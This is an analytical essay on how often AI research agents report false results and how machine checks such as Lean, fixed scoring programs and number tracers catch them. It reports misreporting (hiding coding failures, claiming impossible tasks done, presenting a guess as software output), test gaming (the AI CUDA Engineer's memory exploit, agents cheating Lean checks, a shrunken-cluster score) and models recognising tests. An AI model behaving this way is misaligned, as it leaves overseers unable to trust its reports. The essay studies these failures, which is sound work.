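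Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a cautious model gets 60 of 100 questions right and two wrong. If each wrong answer loses one point, the cautious model scores 58 and Fable 5.2 scores 67. If each loses three points, the cautious model scores 54 and Fable 5.2 scores 43. A researcher looking for ideas might prefer Fable 5.2, but one who needs figures for an expensive training run might do better with the cautious model.

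### Faithfulness to documents

Recall matters less when an agent can look things up, but the agent still has to report accurately what the source contains. A model can misreport a source even when the correct information is in its input, and it can also describe a document that isn't there.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows that Anthropic tests such input hallucinations separately from factual ones. Claude Opus 4.7 was better at avoiding them on one test (89.5% of cases, against 84.8% for Mythos Preview), and Mythos Preview was better on another (93.8% against 91.8%). Opus 4.7 challenged false premises in users' questions only 77.2% of the time. Both models date from the spring of 2026, and there is less evidence of a trend in input hallucinations than in factual recall.

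Some tests have started to penalise hallucination more heavily. In a legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis now checks each document against its sources and gives no credit to any with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This kind of test resembles research more than a quiz does, because one invented result can make an otherwise good research report useless.

### Honest reports of the model's own work

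Researchers who delegate experiments to an AI agent depend most on accurate reports of what it did. These reports have become much more accurate, but progress has been uneven. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites an Anthropic test in which Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI's models got worse at reporting their work accurately before they got better. The safety organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. In OpenAI's later tests, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When the search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to say so ten times as often. OpenAI picked coding tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and left out instructions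 that normally discourage it, so the ratios are more informative than the rates would be.

In September, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reported further cases of OpenAI models hiding mistakes and making up data. The six incidents show that this happens outside tests designed to provoke it, but not how often.

GPT-6.2 then reversed some of the gain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report that OpenAI's tests found GPT-6.2 Astra twice as likely to hide coding failures. If this is the same behaviour as in the September tests, and the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, the new model would still do it only half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.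 The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋*, reports that developers who tried GPT-6.2 complained of more hallucination despite its high benchmark scores. Such complaints are weak evidence, but they are consistent with OpenAI's findings.

Honesty tests may also be getting less reliable. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI saw more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being tested than it saw with GPT-6 Astra. If a model reported more honestly when it recognised a test than it did in ordinary work, tests would overstate its honesty.

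The three abilities are therefore improving at different speeds. Factual recall has improved most clearly, probably because a model that knows more has fewer questions it can get wrong. Honest reporting depends more on what training rewards, so a more capable new model can still be worse at it.

### Fewer errors per statement, more errors in total

Even a steady fall in the error rate doesn't guarantee fewer false statements. GPT-5.2 Thinking got about 0.8% of its claims wrong with web access, but 5.8% of its responses contained a major error because each response contains several claims. Research reports contain many more. The table uses invented figures to compare an older agent with a newer one that has a quarter of the error rate per statement but writes longer reports and twice as many of them.

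| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 2% | 0.5% |
| Statements per report | 20 | 200 |
| Reports with at least one false statement | 33% | 63% |
| Reports per week | 10 | 20 |
| False statements per week | 4 | 20 |

People also give better models harder tasks, and the models make more mistakes on these than on the old ones. The amount of work can grow quickly too. If the number of statements models make grew a hundredfold, as the coding agents' share of OpenAI's research computing did, the error rate would have to fall by 99% to keep the number of false statements constant.

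A smaller share of the newer agent's statements in the table is false, so it is still more useful if its extra statements are worth having. But a reviewer who reads everything has to check 4,000 statements a week instead of 200, and finds an error in every 200 statements on average instead of every 50.

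## How often AI research agents report false results

The comparison of an older and a newer agent used invented error rates. Several research groups have measured real ones by giving agents a research task and checking the finished paper against every file the agents produced. The share of papers containing false statements ranged from 5% to 100%, depending on the agent, the task and what the group counted as false.

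### The first measurements

The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, was one of the first systems to turn a research idea into a finished paper. Beel and colleagues evaluated it independently in 2025 and, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, found hallucinated numerical results in its manuscripts, as well as experiments that did not support the stated conclusions. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, its developers also list hallucinations, such as inaccurate citations, among its common failures. One of its papers passed peer review at a workshop, but people had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, partly by checking that the code did what the idea required. We therefore can't infer much from that success about how often its unfiltered papers were sound.

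The benchmark MLR-Bench, also from 2025, produced the first widely quoted rate. It tested coding agents on open-ended machine-learning tasks and found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) describes how some of these failures arose when an experiment crashed and the agent filled in the missing results with simulated output. The 80% includes unverifiable results as well as invented ones, and the agents tested are now several generations old.

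### Papers compared with their files

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three coding agents each write three papers on each of 13 computer-science topics, for a total of 117. For each paper, the agent chose its own question, ran the experiments and wrote up the results. Two team members then inspected every paper and its files. They focused on questions with a definite answer, such as whether the reported numbers matched the recorded results and whether the cited works existed.

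| Agent | Papers with results that did not match the files | Papers with fabricated references |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, with GPT-5.4 | 2 of 39 (5%) | 3 of 39 (8%) |
| Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 of 39 (31%) | 14 of 39 (36%) |
| Kimi Code, with Kimi K2.5 | 30 of 39 (77%) | 28 of 39 (72%) |

The agents had the same topics, guidelines and hardware, so the fifteenfold difference in mismatched results must come mostly from the agents. Zhang and colleagues connect it with how each agent worked. Kimi Code presented a new method in 79% of its papers but spent only about four hours on each project, which left little time for the experiments that a new method needs. Codex spent nearly seven hours and mostly wrote cautious empirical studies. Time alone doesn't explain the difference, because Claude Code took 13 hours and ranked between the other two for mismatched results.

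An agent can report fewer false results by attempting less. Codex was cautious, and as a result many of its experiments were too small to settle the question. The team judged that none of the 117 papers, from any agent, would be accepted at a leading conference.

False results were hard to detect from the text of the papers alone. Almost a third of Claude Code's papers contained results that didn't match the files, yet a reviewing program given only the manuscripts scored its papers 5.45 on average, slightly above the 5.42 it gave human submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

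In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave newer agents harder problems. They asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers that nobody had published. The 15 problems came from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and scientific machine learning. Nine agents attempted each problem, producing 135 submissions. The agents received the original paper with its code and data, had no time limit and could return to unfinished work up to five times. Their instructions said that every number in their own papers had to trace to an entry in the logs.

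GPT-6 Astra judged each of the 135 submissions four times against a list of integrity criteria, with access to the paper, code and logs. Only 21 met every criterion.

| Agent's model | Submissions that passed, out of 15 | Integrity criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% |
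| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% |

The all-or-nothing rule makes good agents look worse than they are. Each submission was judged on about 18 criteria and failed if it missed any of them. If results on each criterion were independent, an agent that met each one 98% of the time would meet all 18 only about 70% of the time, and at 90% per criterion it would do so about 15% of the time. But the rule doesn't explain why the bottom six agents had no passes, because they still had none when Lee and colleagues lowered the pass mark to 90% of the criteria.

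The most common fault, in 90 submissions, was a mismatch between the paper and the code. Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and the agent claimed work it had not completed in 68. Many submissions had more than one of these faults.

Some of the false statements were minor. One paper reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320. Another reported ten repeat runs when there were nine, though an average over nine is usually about as informative. Other false statements were more serious. For example, one paper described a term in its model that the final simulation never applied. More papers therefore contain a false statement than a false conclusion, but Lee and colleagues didn't measure how many more.

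To find out why, they read the records of 64 submissions and found that in 58 the agent had accepted a weak check as proof that its work was complete. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of methods at two problem sizes but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing runs against the same incomplete schedule. The program reported that all 41 runs had finished, so the agent never noticed the four it had left out.

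Once Alfaqeeh and colleagues accounted for the agent and the problem, the length of a run did not predict how many integrity criteria a submission met, even though longer runs give an agent more chances to lose track of what it did. Submissions that passed had taken a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 9.2 for those that failed, but the slowest agents were also among the least accurate.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

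A submission could fail because of invented results or careless reporting, and the overall verdict doesn't show which. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore examined all 540 judgments from this benchmark, four for each submission, criterion by criterion. Submissions failed the criterion that the paper must match the code 52% of the time, and the criterion that numbers must be traceable 38% of the time. They almost never failed the criteria aimed at outright cheating. For example, the judge found results typed directly into the code in only about 1% of the cases where it looked for them.

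They then took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and searched the agents' files by hand for the source of each.

| What the search found | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The result that the paper described | 158 |
| The same value, but for a different experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| No source in the available files | 6 |
| Not a result (a setting, or a mistake in extracting the number) | 45 |

Of the 211 real results, 53 had no proper support, and 47 of those 53 (89%) appeared in the files, but for something else. Adjusting for how the team chose the sample lowers that share to 81%, the "four in five" given earlier. After the same adjustment, roughly a quarter of all reported results in one part of the sample had no support, and nearly a third in another. This is the closest available estimate of an error rate per number, but it comes from a handful of papers and mostly from agents that did badly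 on the benchmark.

In one of the 47 errors, a paper reported a number that was in the agent's files but measured something else. The paper gave the relative error of its new encoder, the part of a model that turns raw data into an internal form, as 0.045. A search of the files finds 0.0453, which rounds to that value. But 0.0453 is labeled as a standard deviation, a measure of how much the errors varied, rather than their average. It also comes from a different experiment, an ablation run.

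A standard deviation can be small even when the errors are large. If a method's errors in three runs were 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, the average would be 0.15 and the standard deviation 0.05. A paper that gave 0.05 as the average error would make the method look three times as accurate as it was.

The other misattributed numbers included these:

| What the paper reported | What the value was in the files |
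|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new method's quantum simulation, 0.9992 | The result of the baseline |
| Average error over three runs | The error of a single run |
| Error of the control experiment, 0.144 | The error of a different version of the model |
| Increase in the number of quantum operations, 1.57 times | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

The first error could reverse a paper's conclusion, because it credits the new method with the performance of the method it was supposed to improve on.

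The last row points to a weakness in the finding. An agent seems unlikely to mistake a timer reading for a count of quantum operations. It may have invented the 1.57, or calculated it without saving the result, and the timer reading may match by coincidence. Such coincidences are common because the files contain so many numbers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered the last digits of real results to make values that were certainly wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the agent's files. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 matched something in the files. At the 88% rate, about 47 would match even if agents had invented all 53.

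The agents did not necessarily invent all of these numbers. The altered values were very close to real results, where matches are most likely, and the matching entry was wholly unrelated to the claim in only a few of the 47 cases. Reporting a standard deviation in place of an average looks like a genuine mix-up, but in a file with hundreds of similar results, a related entry can also match by chance. Misattribution is clearly common in this benchmark, though the exact share of four in five is less certain than it looks.

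The hand labels are otherwise fairly reliable. Two members of the team labelled 48 of the numbers separately and agreed on 94% of them. When one of them relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, a quarter of the labels changed, always towards "wrong source". The original labels may therefore slightly understate the agents' errors.

### Faults that a search of the files can miss

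A reported number can match the agent's files and still mislead if the agent ran many experiments and reported only the luckiest result. The judge in *Into the Unknown* recorded selective reporting in only 5% of the cases it checked for the problem. Owen and Bye found two leading models reporting selectively on InnovationEval.

The agents in that test had to match the gain from a training technique in a recent human paper they had not seen. Their best efforts used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time and reached 15% of that gain. Alfaqeeh and colleagues add that little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the effect of picking the best runs. A search of the files would not have flagged any of those scores, because each came from the right run. InnovationEval is too small to estimate how often agents report results selectively, but it suggests that 5% may be an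 undercount.

Agents can also waste a lot of work without reporting anything false. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (*AutoResearch at Production Scale*, 2026) ran agents for twelve weeks on two systems behind Amazon's book recommendations. The agents proposed changes, and a program that they couldn't alter computed the scores, so they had little opportunity to misreport a headline result. Over more than 220 experiments, the team recorded five kinds of failure, but none of these measures how often the agents reported false results.

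About 18% of the experiments on the more expensive system failed for technical reasons, such as running out of memory. On the cheaper system, eleven experiments in a row failed in the same way before a person stepped in. An agent also tested a setting at least six times despite its own instructions not to try it again, each time giving a reason why the result might now be different.

The fixed program did not prevent misleading scores. One system sorted books into groups and received a higher score when the books in a group were more alike. The agent raised this score by making the groups smaller, until many contained a single book and were useless for browsing. The score was accurate, but it no longer measured what the team wanted. The team added more criteria, but no run met all of them.

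Even so, the agents' best designs improved the two systems' main scores 1.8-fold and 2.1-fold over versions that engineers had tuned by hand. Agents can waste a large share of their experiments and still produce a large net gain if a reliable program identifies the successes. The wasted experiments would have done much more damage if the agents had also measured their own results.

### How far the rates depend on the judge

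Most of these rates come from an AI judge, and a different judge can produce very different rates. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions from *Into the Unknown* using the same criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them, and GPT-6 Astra passed 6. The two judges disagreed on eight submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient on seven of those.

The team had deliberately included many of the submissions that passed the first time, so the 12 passes can't simply be scaled up to all 135 submissions. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 7 of the 24 submissions that GPT-6 Astra had failed and 5 of the 6 that GPT-6 Astra had passed. If those proportions held for all 135, about 51 would pass instead of 21. Roughly three-fifths would still fail under the more lenient judge, but this estimate rests on very few cases.

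Nobody has settled which judge was right when the two disagreed. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues had each judge grade 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, giving the same integrity verdict all four times for 87% of submissions, compared with 69% for Claude Opus 5.5. But a consistent judge can still be too strict. Lee and colleagues also compared GPT-6 Astra's verdicts with those of the scientists who had set the problems, and they matched on all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal. The scientists had received the papers but not the logs, so their agreement is weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra was right about whether numbers matched the records.

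GPT-6 Astra also judged its own work and gave it the highest marks. Favouritism probably doesn't explain its whole lead. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues grouped the agents by developer, Claude Opus 5.5's marks produced the same order, with OpenAI's models first, Anthropic's second and open-weight models, which anyone can download, last. Zhang and colleagues also found that order when they inspected different papers by older models. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the pass rates.

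People have also checked some of the passages that AI judges flagged as hallucinations. Woo and colleagues compared their own research system, YouRA, with two others on ten tasks from MLR-Bench. Each system ran with the same three Claude models and wrote 30 papers. Four AI judges looked for hallucinations in the papers, and three people then examined 270 of the flagged passages.

| What the judges flagged | Flags checked | Confirmed by people |
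|---|---|---|
| A method that did not match the work | 102 | 90% |
| Faked experimental results | 85 | 75% |
| Mathematical errors | 21 | 71% |
| Citations that do not exist or are incorrect | 62 | 52% |
| All flags | 270 | 75% |

Human reviewers found that a quarter of the judges' flags were false alarms, as were nearly half of the flags on citations. This check could only lower the measured error rates, because nobody searched the unflagged passages for errors the judges had missed. If the judges missed one real error for every false alarm, their total would be about right. The human verdicts are also uncertain, since a fourth person reviewed 90 of them and agreed with the original verdict on 77%.

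Judges can miss errors partly because they check so little. The papers from *Into the Unknown* that Alfaqeeh and colleagues could process contained about 147 numerical claims each, not counting whole numbers. As a judge, GPT-6 Astra had only two or three criteria per submission about tracing numbers. It rated Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol, but an automatic program could trace only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers to a source, compared with 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The program misses many genuine sources, so the other 86% are not all errors. Claude Opus 5.5 may still have been careful with its headline figures and less careful with the rest.

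The software around a model also matters, so a rate measured for a model in one system may not hold in another. In the YouRA comparison, multiplying the number of flags by the share that people confirmed gives an estimated 429 real hallucinations for MLR-Agent (the system that comes with the benchmark), 317 for YouRA and 298 for a later version of the AI Scientist. The difference between the last two is small enough to be chance, but MLR-Agent was clearly worse with the same models. Two AI reviewers also agreed that 27 of YouRA's 30 papers rested on real data, compared with 17 for the AI Scientist and 11 for MLR-Agent. YouRA's developers ran the comparison, and because the systems had different tools, it doesn't isolate the effect of any one design.

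### What the rates imply about leading laboratories

None of these studies examined work inside a leading AI company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports the figures that OpenAI published in November on its own research, but they count tasks that agents finished without human help, and a finished task can still end in an inaccurate report. Udinmwen also writes that the researchers who use coding agents most run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs. At that volume, probably no one checks every reported figure against its source.

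False reports may be less common in such a company than in the benchmarks, for several reasons. Its staff can give agents narrower tasks, in code the staff know well, and can have a fixed program compute the results, as Amazon's team did. They also use the strongest models, and GPT-6 Astra met 98% of the integrity criteria, while several older or cheaper models met about 60%. An agent that reports to a colleague can say that nothing worked, whereas the benchmark agents had to produce a paper. A second agent can also catch some errors, as coordinating agents did in the shadow evaluations when they caught false reports from their helpers.

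Other differences point the opposite way. Company projects can be longer and involve many more agents, and their reviewers may be short of time. Newer models are also not always more accurate. Claude Opus 5 met fewer of the integrity criteria than Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's own tests found that GPT-6.2 Astra reported less honestly than GPT-6 Astra. *Into the Unknown* did not include GPT-6.2 Astra.

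Two of Codex's 39 papers, or 5%, did not match their files. That is also the error rate in the earlier example of 100 changes to a training recipe, where only five changes helped and about half of the apparent improvements were false. With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval for Codex's rate runs from about 1% to 17%. In the same example, an error rate of 1% would make about one in six of the apparent improvements false, and a rate of 17% would make about four in five false.

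Those proportions hold only if every mismatch reverses a report's conclusion. Reporting ten runs instead of nine would seldom do so, but crediting a new recipe with the baseline's score easily could. A laboratory would need to know how often each kind of mismatch occurs in its own work to tell how much of its research the errors spoil.

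## Whether checking can be left to machines

Hallucination limits AI research most when people have to find the false results. If a program can reject them, they waste only the computing power used to produce them. Suppose an agent's attempts at a problem are right 1% of the time. It needs 100 attempts on average to get one right answer, and a checker that never accepts a wrong answer will pick it out. But if the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, about half of the answers it accepts are false, and a person has to recheck them.

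Ding and colleagues rank checks by how hard they are for a system to pass without being right. Proof checkers rank first, then tests that run the code, and a model's own opinion ranks last. The table applies the same idea to the outputs of AI research.

| Output | What can check it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement means what the author intended |
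| Code | Automatic tests | Any case the tests leave out |
| Training speed or loss (prediction error) | A fixed program that times the run and scores the model | Lucky runs, leaked test data and faults in the program |
| Experimental result | An independent repeat | Mistakes that both experiments share |
| Interpretation | An expert or another model | Whether the explanation is true |
| Choice of question | Very little until the work is done | Whether the question was worth the effort |

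### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author states a theorem in Lean and then proves it step by step. Lean turns the proof into a long record that uses only basic rules of logic, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds.

The square of an odd number, for example, is odd because an odd number has the form 2*k* + 1, and its square is 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1, or 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1. If a model writes 2(2*k*² + *k*) + 1 instead, the line looks plausible and the conclusion is still true, but the algebra is wrong and Lean rejects the step. The model can then use the error message to try again. Lecture notes from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, treat the model as untrusted for this reason and add that "no hallucinated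 proof survives".

Until recently, writing proofs this way was too slow for most research. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) calls the work "excruciatingly tedious". AI has made it much faster. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow into Lean and verify it.

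Machines can check proofs that would take a person decades to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a proof that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made with Claude and released in November. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. There was no human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a mathematician 34 years to check at 20 pages a day. The Lean community confirmed the proof the day after its release. Any false steps Claude took along the way did not affect the result, though mathematicians may need years to understand why the proof works.

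### What the proof checker leaves to people

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard suggests asking of AI-written Lean code whether the formal statement matches the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it relies on a fault in Lean's kernel.

A hallucination is most likely to go unnoticed in the formal statement. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. It looks right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

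Nobody can prove that version, so the mistake would be noticed. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Kontorovich gives the example of a theorem that for any positive number, there is a natural number *N* such that 1/*N* is smaller. Lean defines 1/0 as 0 to avoid constant checks for division by zero. Setting *N* to 0 therefore proves the theorem immediately, without establishing anything about large numbers.

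A Lean file may also prove less than the paper it comes with. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. In about 38 of 290 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. Three papers from the release, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

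Checking a statement usually takes far less work than checking its proof, but it can still take a lot. In an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the essential definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Machines can also help check statements. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof tries to disprove each statement while it tries to prove it, and in Kontorovich's experiments it disproved many that were missing an assumption.

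The kernel itself can be wrong. In July 2026, Lean accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers, because of a fault in the kernel. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers as saying they released a fix one hour after receiving the report. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have the same fault, but The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that a single proof could exploit faults in both programs.

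An ordinary mistake is very unlikely to hit such a fault, but a system that searches for anything the checker will accept is more likely to find one. The Next Web reports that when DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures in Lean, 14% cheated after being told not to. Lean's developers therefore recommend checking untrusted proofs with a separate tool, which also stops a proof from tampering with the checker while it runs. This tool blocked another kernel fault, found in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the one behind the Collatz "disproof".

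Users also have to run the checker themselves, because an agent could report that Lean had accepted its proof without having run Lean. Kontorovich describes a similar case, in which Gemini wrote correct code to calculate a property of a curve and reported that the answer was one, when it was two. A safety setting had blocked the model's access to the mathematics software, so it had guessed the answer and presented the guess as the program's output.

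### Why most machine-learning claims have no proof checker

A claim that one training recipe is better than another has to be tested by experiment, because it can't be proved from axioms. The result depends on the data, the size of the model and the random numbers used in training, and each run gives only one noisy measurement. Suppose scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, as in the earlier example of the overnight experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of three points at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about five runs of each recipe, and for a gain of one point, about 40. Even then, the result may not hold for a larger model.

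Ding and colleagues point out that a paper can report a correct result but explain it wrongly. A program might confirm that a recipe scored 84%, and a second team might get the same score. Neither check would show whether the recipe works for the reason given in the paper. An ablation study can test an explanation, but someone has to decide which other explanations to rule out.

One report can contain claims that need very different checks. Ding and colleagues warn that the best-supported claim can make the others look more reliable than they are. Outsiders also often can't repeat the experiments. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

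### A faulty test and the AI CUDA Engineer

A timing program can be wrong, even though speed looks like one of the easiest things to check. In February 2025, Sakana AI, the company that built the AI Scientist, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that rewrites code for GPUs. Sakana reported that some of the new code ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the original. Outside programmers soon found that some of the results were false. One piece of code with a reported speed-up of 150 times was actually about three times slower. Sakana acknowledged that the agent had exploited the way the test handled memory, which sometimes let its code avoid the check for correct answers.

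A fault like this is easy to overlook. A typical test runs trusted code, stores the answer, runs the new code and compares the two answers. If the new code can return a piece of memory that still holds the trusted answer, it passes almost instantly without doing the calculation.

More searching makes the problem worse. Suppose one candidate program in 1,000 really is twice as fast, and one in 10,000 exploits a fault that makes it appear 150 times as fast. An agent that tries 100 candidates will probably find neither. An agent that tries 100,000 will find about 100 real improvements and ten false ones, and the false ones will rank highest.

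The CUDA case is old and involved much weaker models than today's. Stronger models may write better code, but they are also better at finding faults in a test. One argument for automatic checking is that a repaired test protects every later experiment, whereas a person checking reports by hand has to start again with each one.

### Tracing a number to its source

A program may be able to check whether a report gives an experiment's result correctly, even if no program can decide whether the experiment was sound. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker for this that uses no language model. It compares the numbers in a paper with the result files that the agent's programs wrote. It ignores the paper's source, the code and the agent's notes, because finding a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.

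The simplest test is whether the number appears anywhere in the files. Most unsupported numbers pass this test because the files contain so many values. If the files held 20,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a made-up figure with four decimal places would have an 86% chance of matching at least one.

The checker therefore goes through three steps:

1. It finds every value in the files that rounds to the number in the paper. A reported 8.04% can match a stored 0.0804.
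2. It scores how well the words around the number in the paper match the labels on each stored value. The score is the number of shared words divided by √(all different words in either place × words in the paper's passage). If the passage has eight words, the label has five and they share three, the score is 3 ÷ √(10 × 8), or 0.34. A 40-word label that shared the same three words would score only 0.16, so long labels that match a little of everything do badly. The best score must reach 0.12.
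3. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The real number must score higher than every decoy, because otherwise the match could easily be a coincidence.

One paper reported an entropy (a measure of disorder) of 0.8749 bits for half of a chain of particles. The checker found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a setting for a training run and scored 0.11. The checker did not certify the number, and the people who labelled the numbers agreed that the match came from the wrong source.

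Steps 2 and 3 catch different errors. With the word score alone, 92% of accepted numbers were traceable, up from 77%. Adding the decoys did not raise that share further, but it cut the checker's acceptance rate for deliberately altered numbers from 19% to 1.3%. The decoys would therefore matter most for an agent that invented its results.

The checker certified 85 numbers in total, and people judged 78 of them traceable to the right result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the passages and the three best matches for each number, and asked it to decide. The table compares the methods on the 211 results that people labelled, 53 of which had no proper support.

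| Method | Numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted | Numbers left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere | 208 | 50 | 3 |
| Claim-to-evidence checker | 85 | 7 | 126 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 169 | 19 | About 42 |

Claude left a person with a third as much work as the other method did, but it let through 19 unsupported numbers, nearly three times as many. All 19 were real values from the wrong source, which is the error the checker was designed to catch. Which method is better depends on how much damage a wrong number would do.

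The checker would save less work on an ordinary paper than the table suggests, because the sample was deliberately chosen to include many numbers that it had certified. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that the checker can certify about 23% of the results in a typical paper from this benchmark, which would leave a person to check 113 results in a paper with 147. Most of those would be fine, since 57% and 72% of the uncertified numbers in the two samples were traceable. A laboratory that discarded every uncertified result would therefore lose a lot of good work.

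Better record-keeping could help more than a better checker. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that agents insert numbers directly from labelled result files instead of retyping them. They expect this would remove most of the misattribution they found. The checker certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, though from only four papers, compared with 8% to 17% for seven other agents.

### Critics and repeated experiments

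Some research systems check the work before they write it up. Chandran and colleagues describe the Amazon team's system for book recommendations, in which one agent writes each training program and another, the Code Fixer, repairs it before it runs. In its first use, the Code Fixer corrected 14 faults. One would have caused a job meant for eight GPUs to run on a single GPU for more than ten hours. Most of the 14 would have wasted computing power rather than produced a false result, but two were in the code that evaluated the model.

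The same system has a critic that redirects the search rather than checking whether results are true. It steps in only when the best score has improved by less than 8% over five experiments. Once, it told the research agent that the problem was in the input data rather than the model. Over the next three experiments, the share of cases in which the system's six recommendations included the customer's next purchase rose from 5.48% to 5.98%. Neither agent questioned whether the team was measuring the right thing, so people still had to review the work between runs.

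Extra checks are more useful when experiments take longer. The Amazon team used the Code Fixer on a system whose experiments took 9 to 19 hours. On another system, where experiments took less than an hour, the team let bad changes run and then automatically reversed them. But an AI checker can become another source of failure. An earlier version of the slower system had a reviewer that described faults for the research agent to fix, and it once returned unreadable output 14 times in a row.

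EvoMap's *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system that uses critics to decide whether to accept a result. Each critic starts with a fresh context, so it sees the hypothesis, the plan and the files but not the reasoning of the agent that did the work. It passes the result, passes it in part or fails it. Unless the result passes fully, the system has to diagnose the problem, revise the work or run it again.

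In one test, the system had to multiply two large grids of numbers in under 200 milliseconds. Its first attempt was fast and accurate enough, but the timings varied too much between runs. The system found that it had measured the total time used by all the processors instead of the time that passed on the clock. If eight processors each work for one second in parallel, the total is eight seconds but only one second passes. After the correction, the task took 3.4 milliseconds. The mistake was found because a rule set before the experiment required consistent timings. Without that rule, a critic might have accepted the first result, because it easily met the speed target.

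EvoMap also counted the confirmed problems in its own system's work and in that of four others. On an image-search task, its system had 5 problems and the others had 11 to 27. The gap was smaller on the multiplication task, where its system had 4 and the others had 5 to 8. EvoMap ran this comparison itself, and two tasks are too few to show how well the critics work in general.

Repeating an experiment is a stronger check than rereading its report. In the earlier example, about ten of 100 changes to a training recipe appeared to help, but only half of them did. Repeating those ten experiments adds about 10% to the computing bill. If the errors are independent, about 95% of the changes that pass twice will be real improvements. Nobody has to read the other 90 reports, so hallucination is a modest burden in this case.

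Repeating a test is useful even when nobody has made a mistake, as the Amazon team's figures show. On the best of 11 test dates, the new recommendations were 1.82 times as good as the hand-tuned version. The average over all 11 dates was 1.63 times, so the improvement was real but smaller than the best date suggested.

Repeating an experiment catches only the errors that the repeat doesn't share with the original. Running the same code again can expose an invented number or a lucky run. Finding a mistake in the code may require another agent to write its own version from the description. Only new test questions will reveal that the old ones leaked into the training data.

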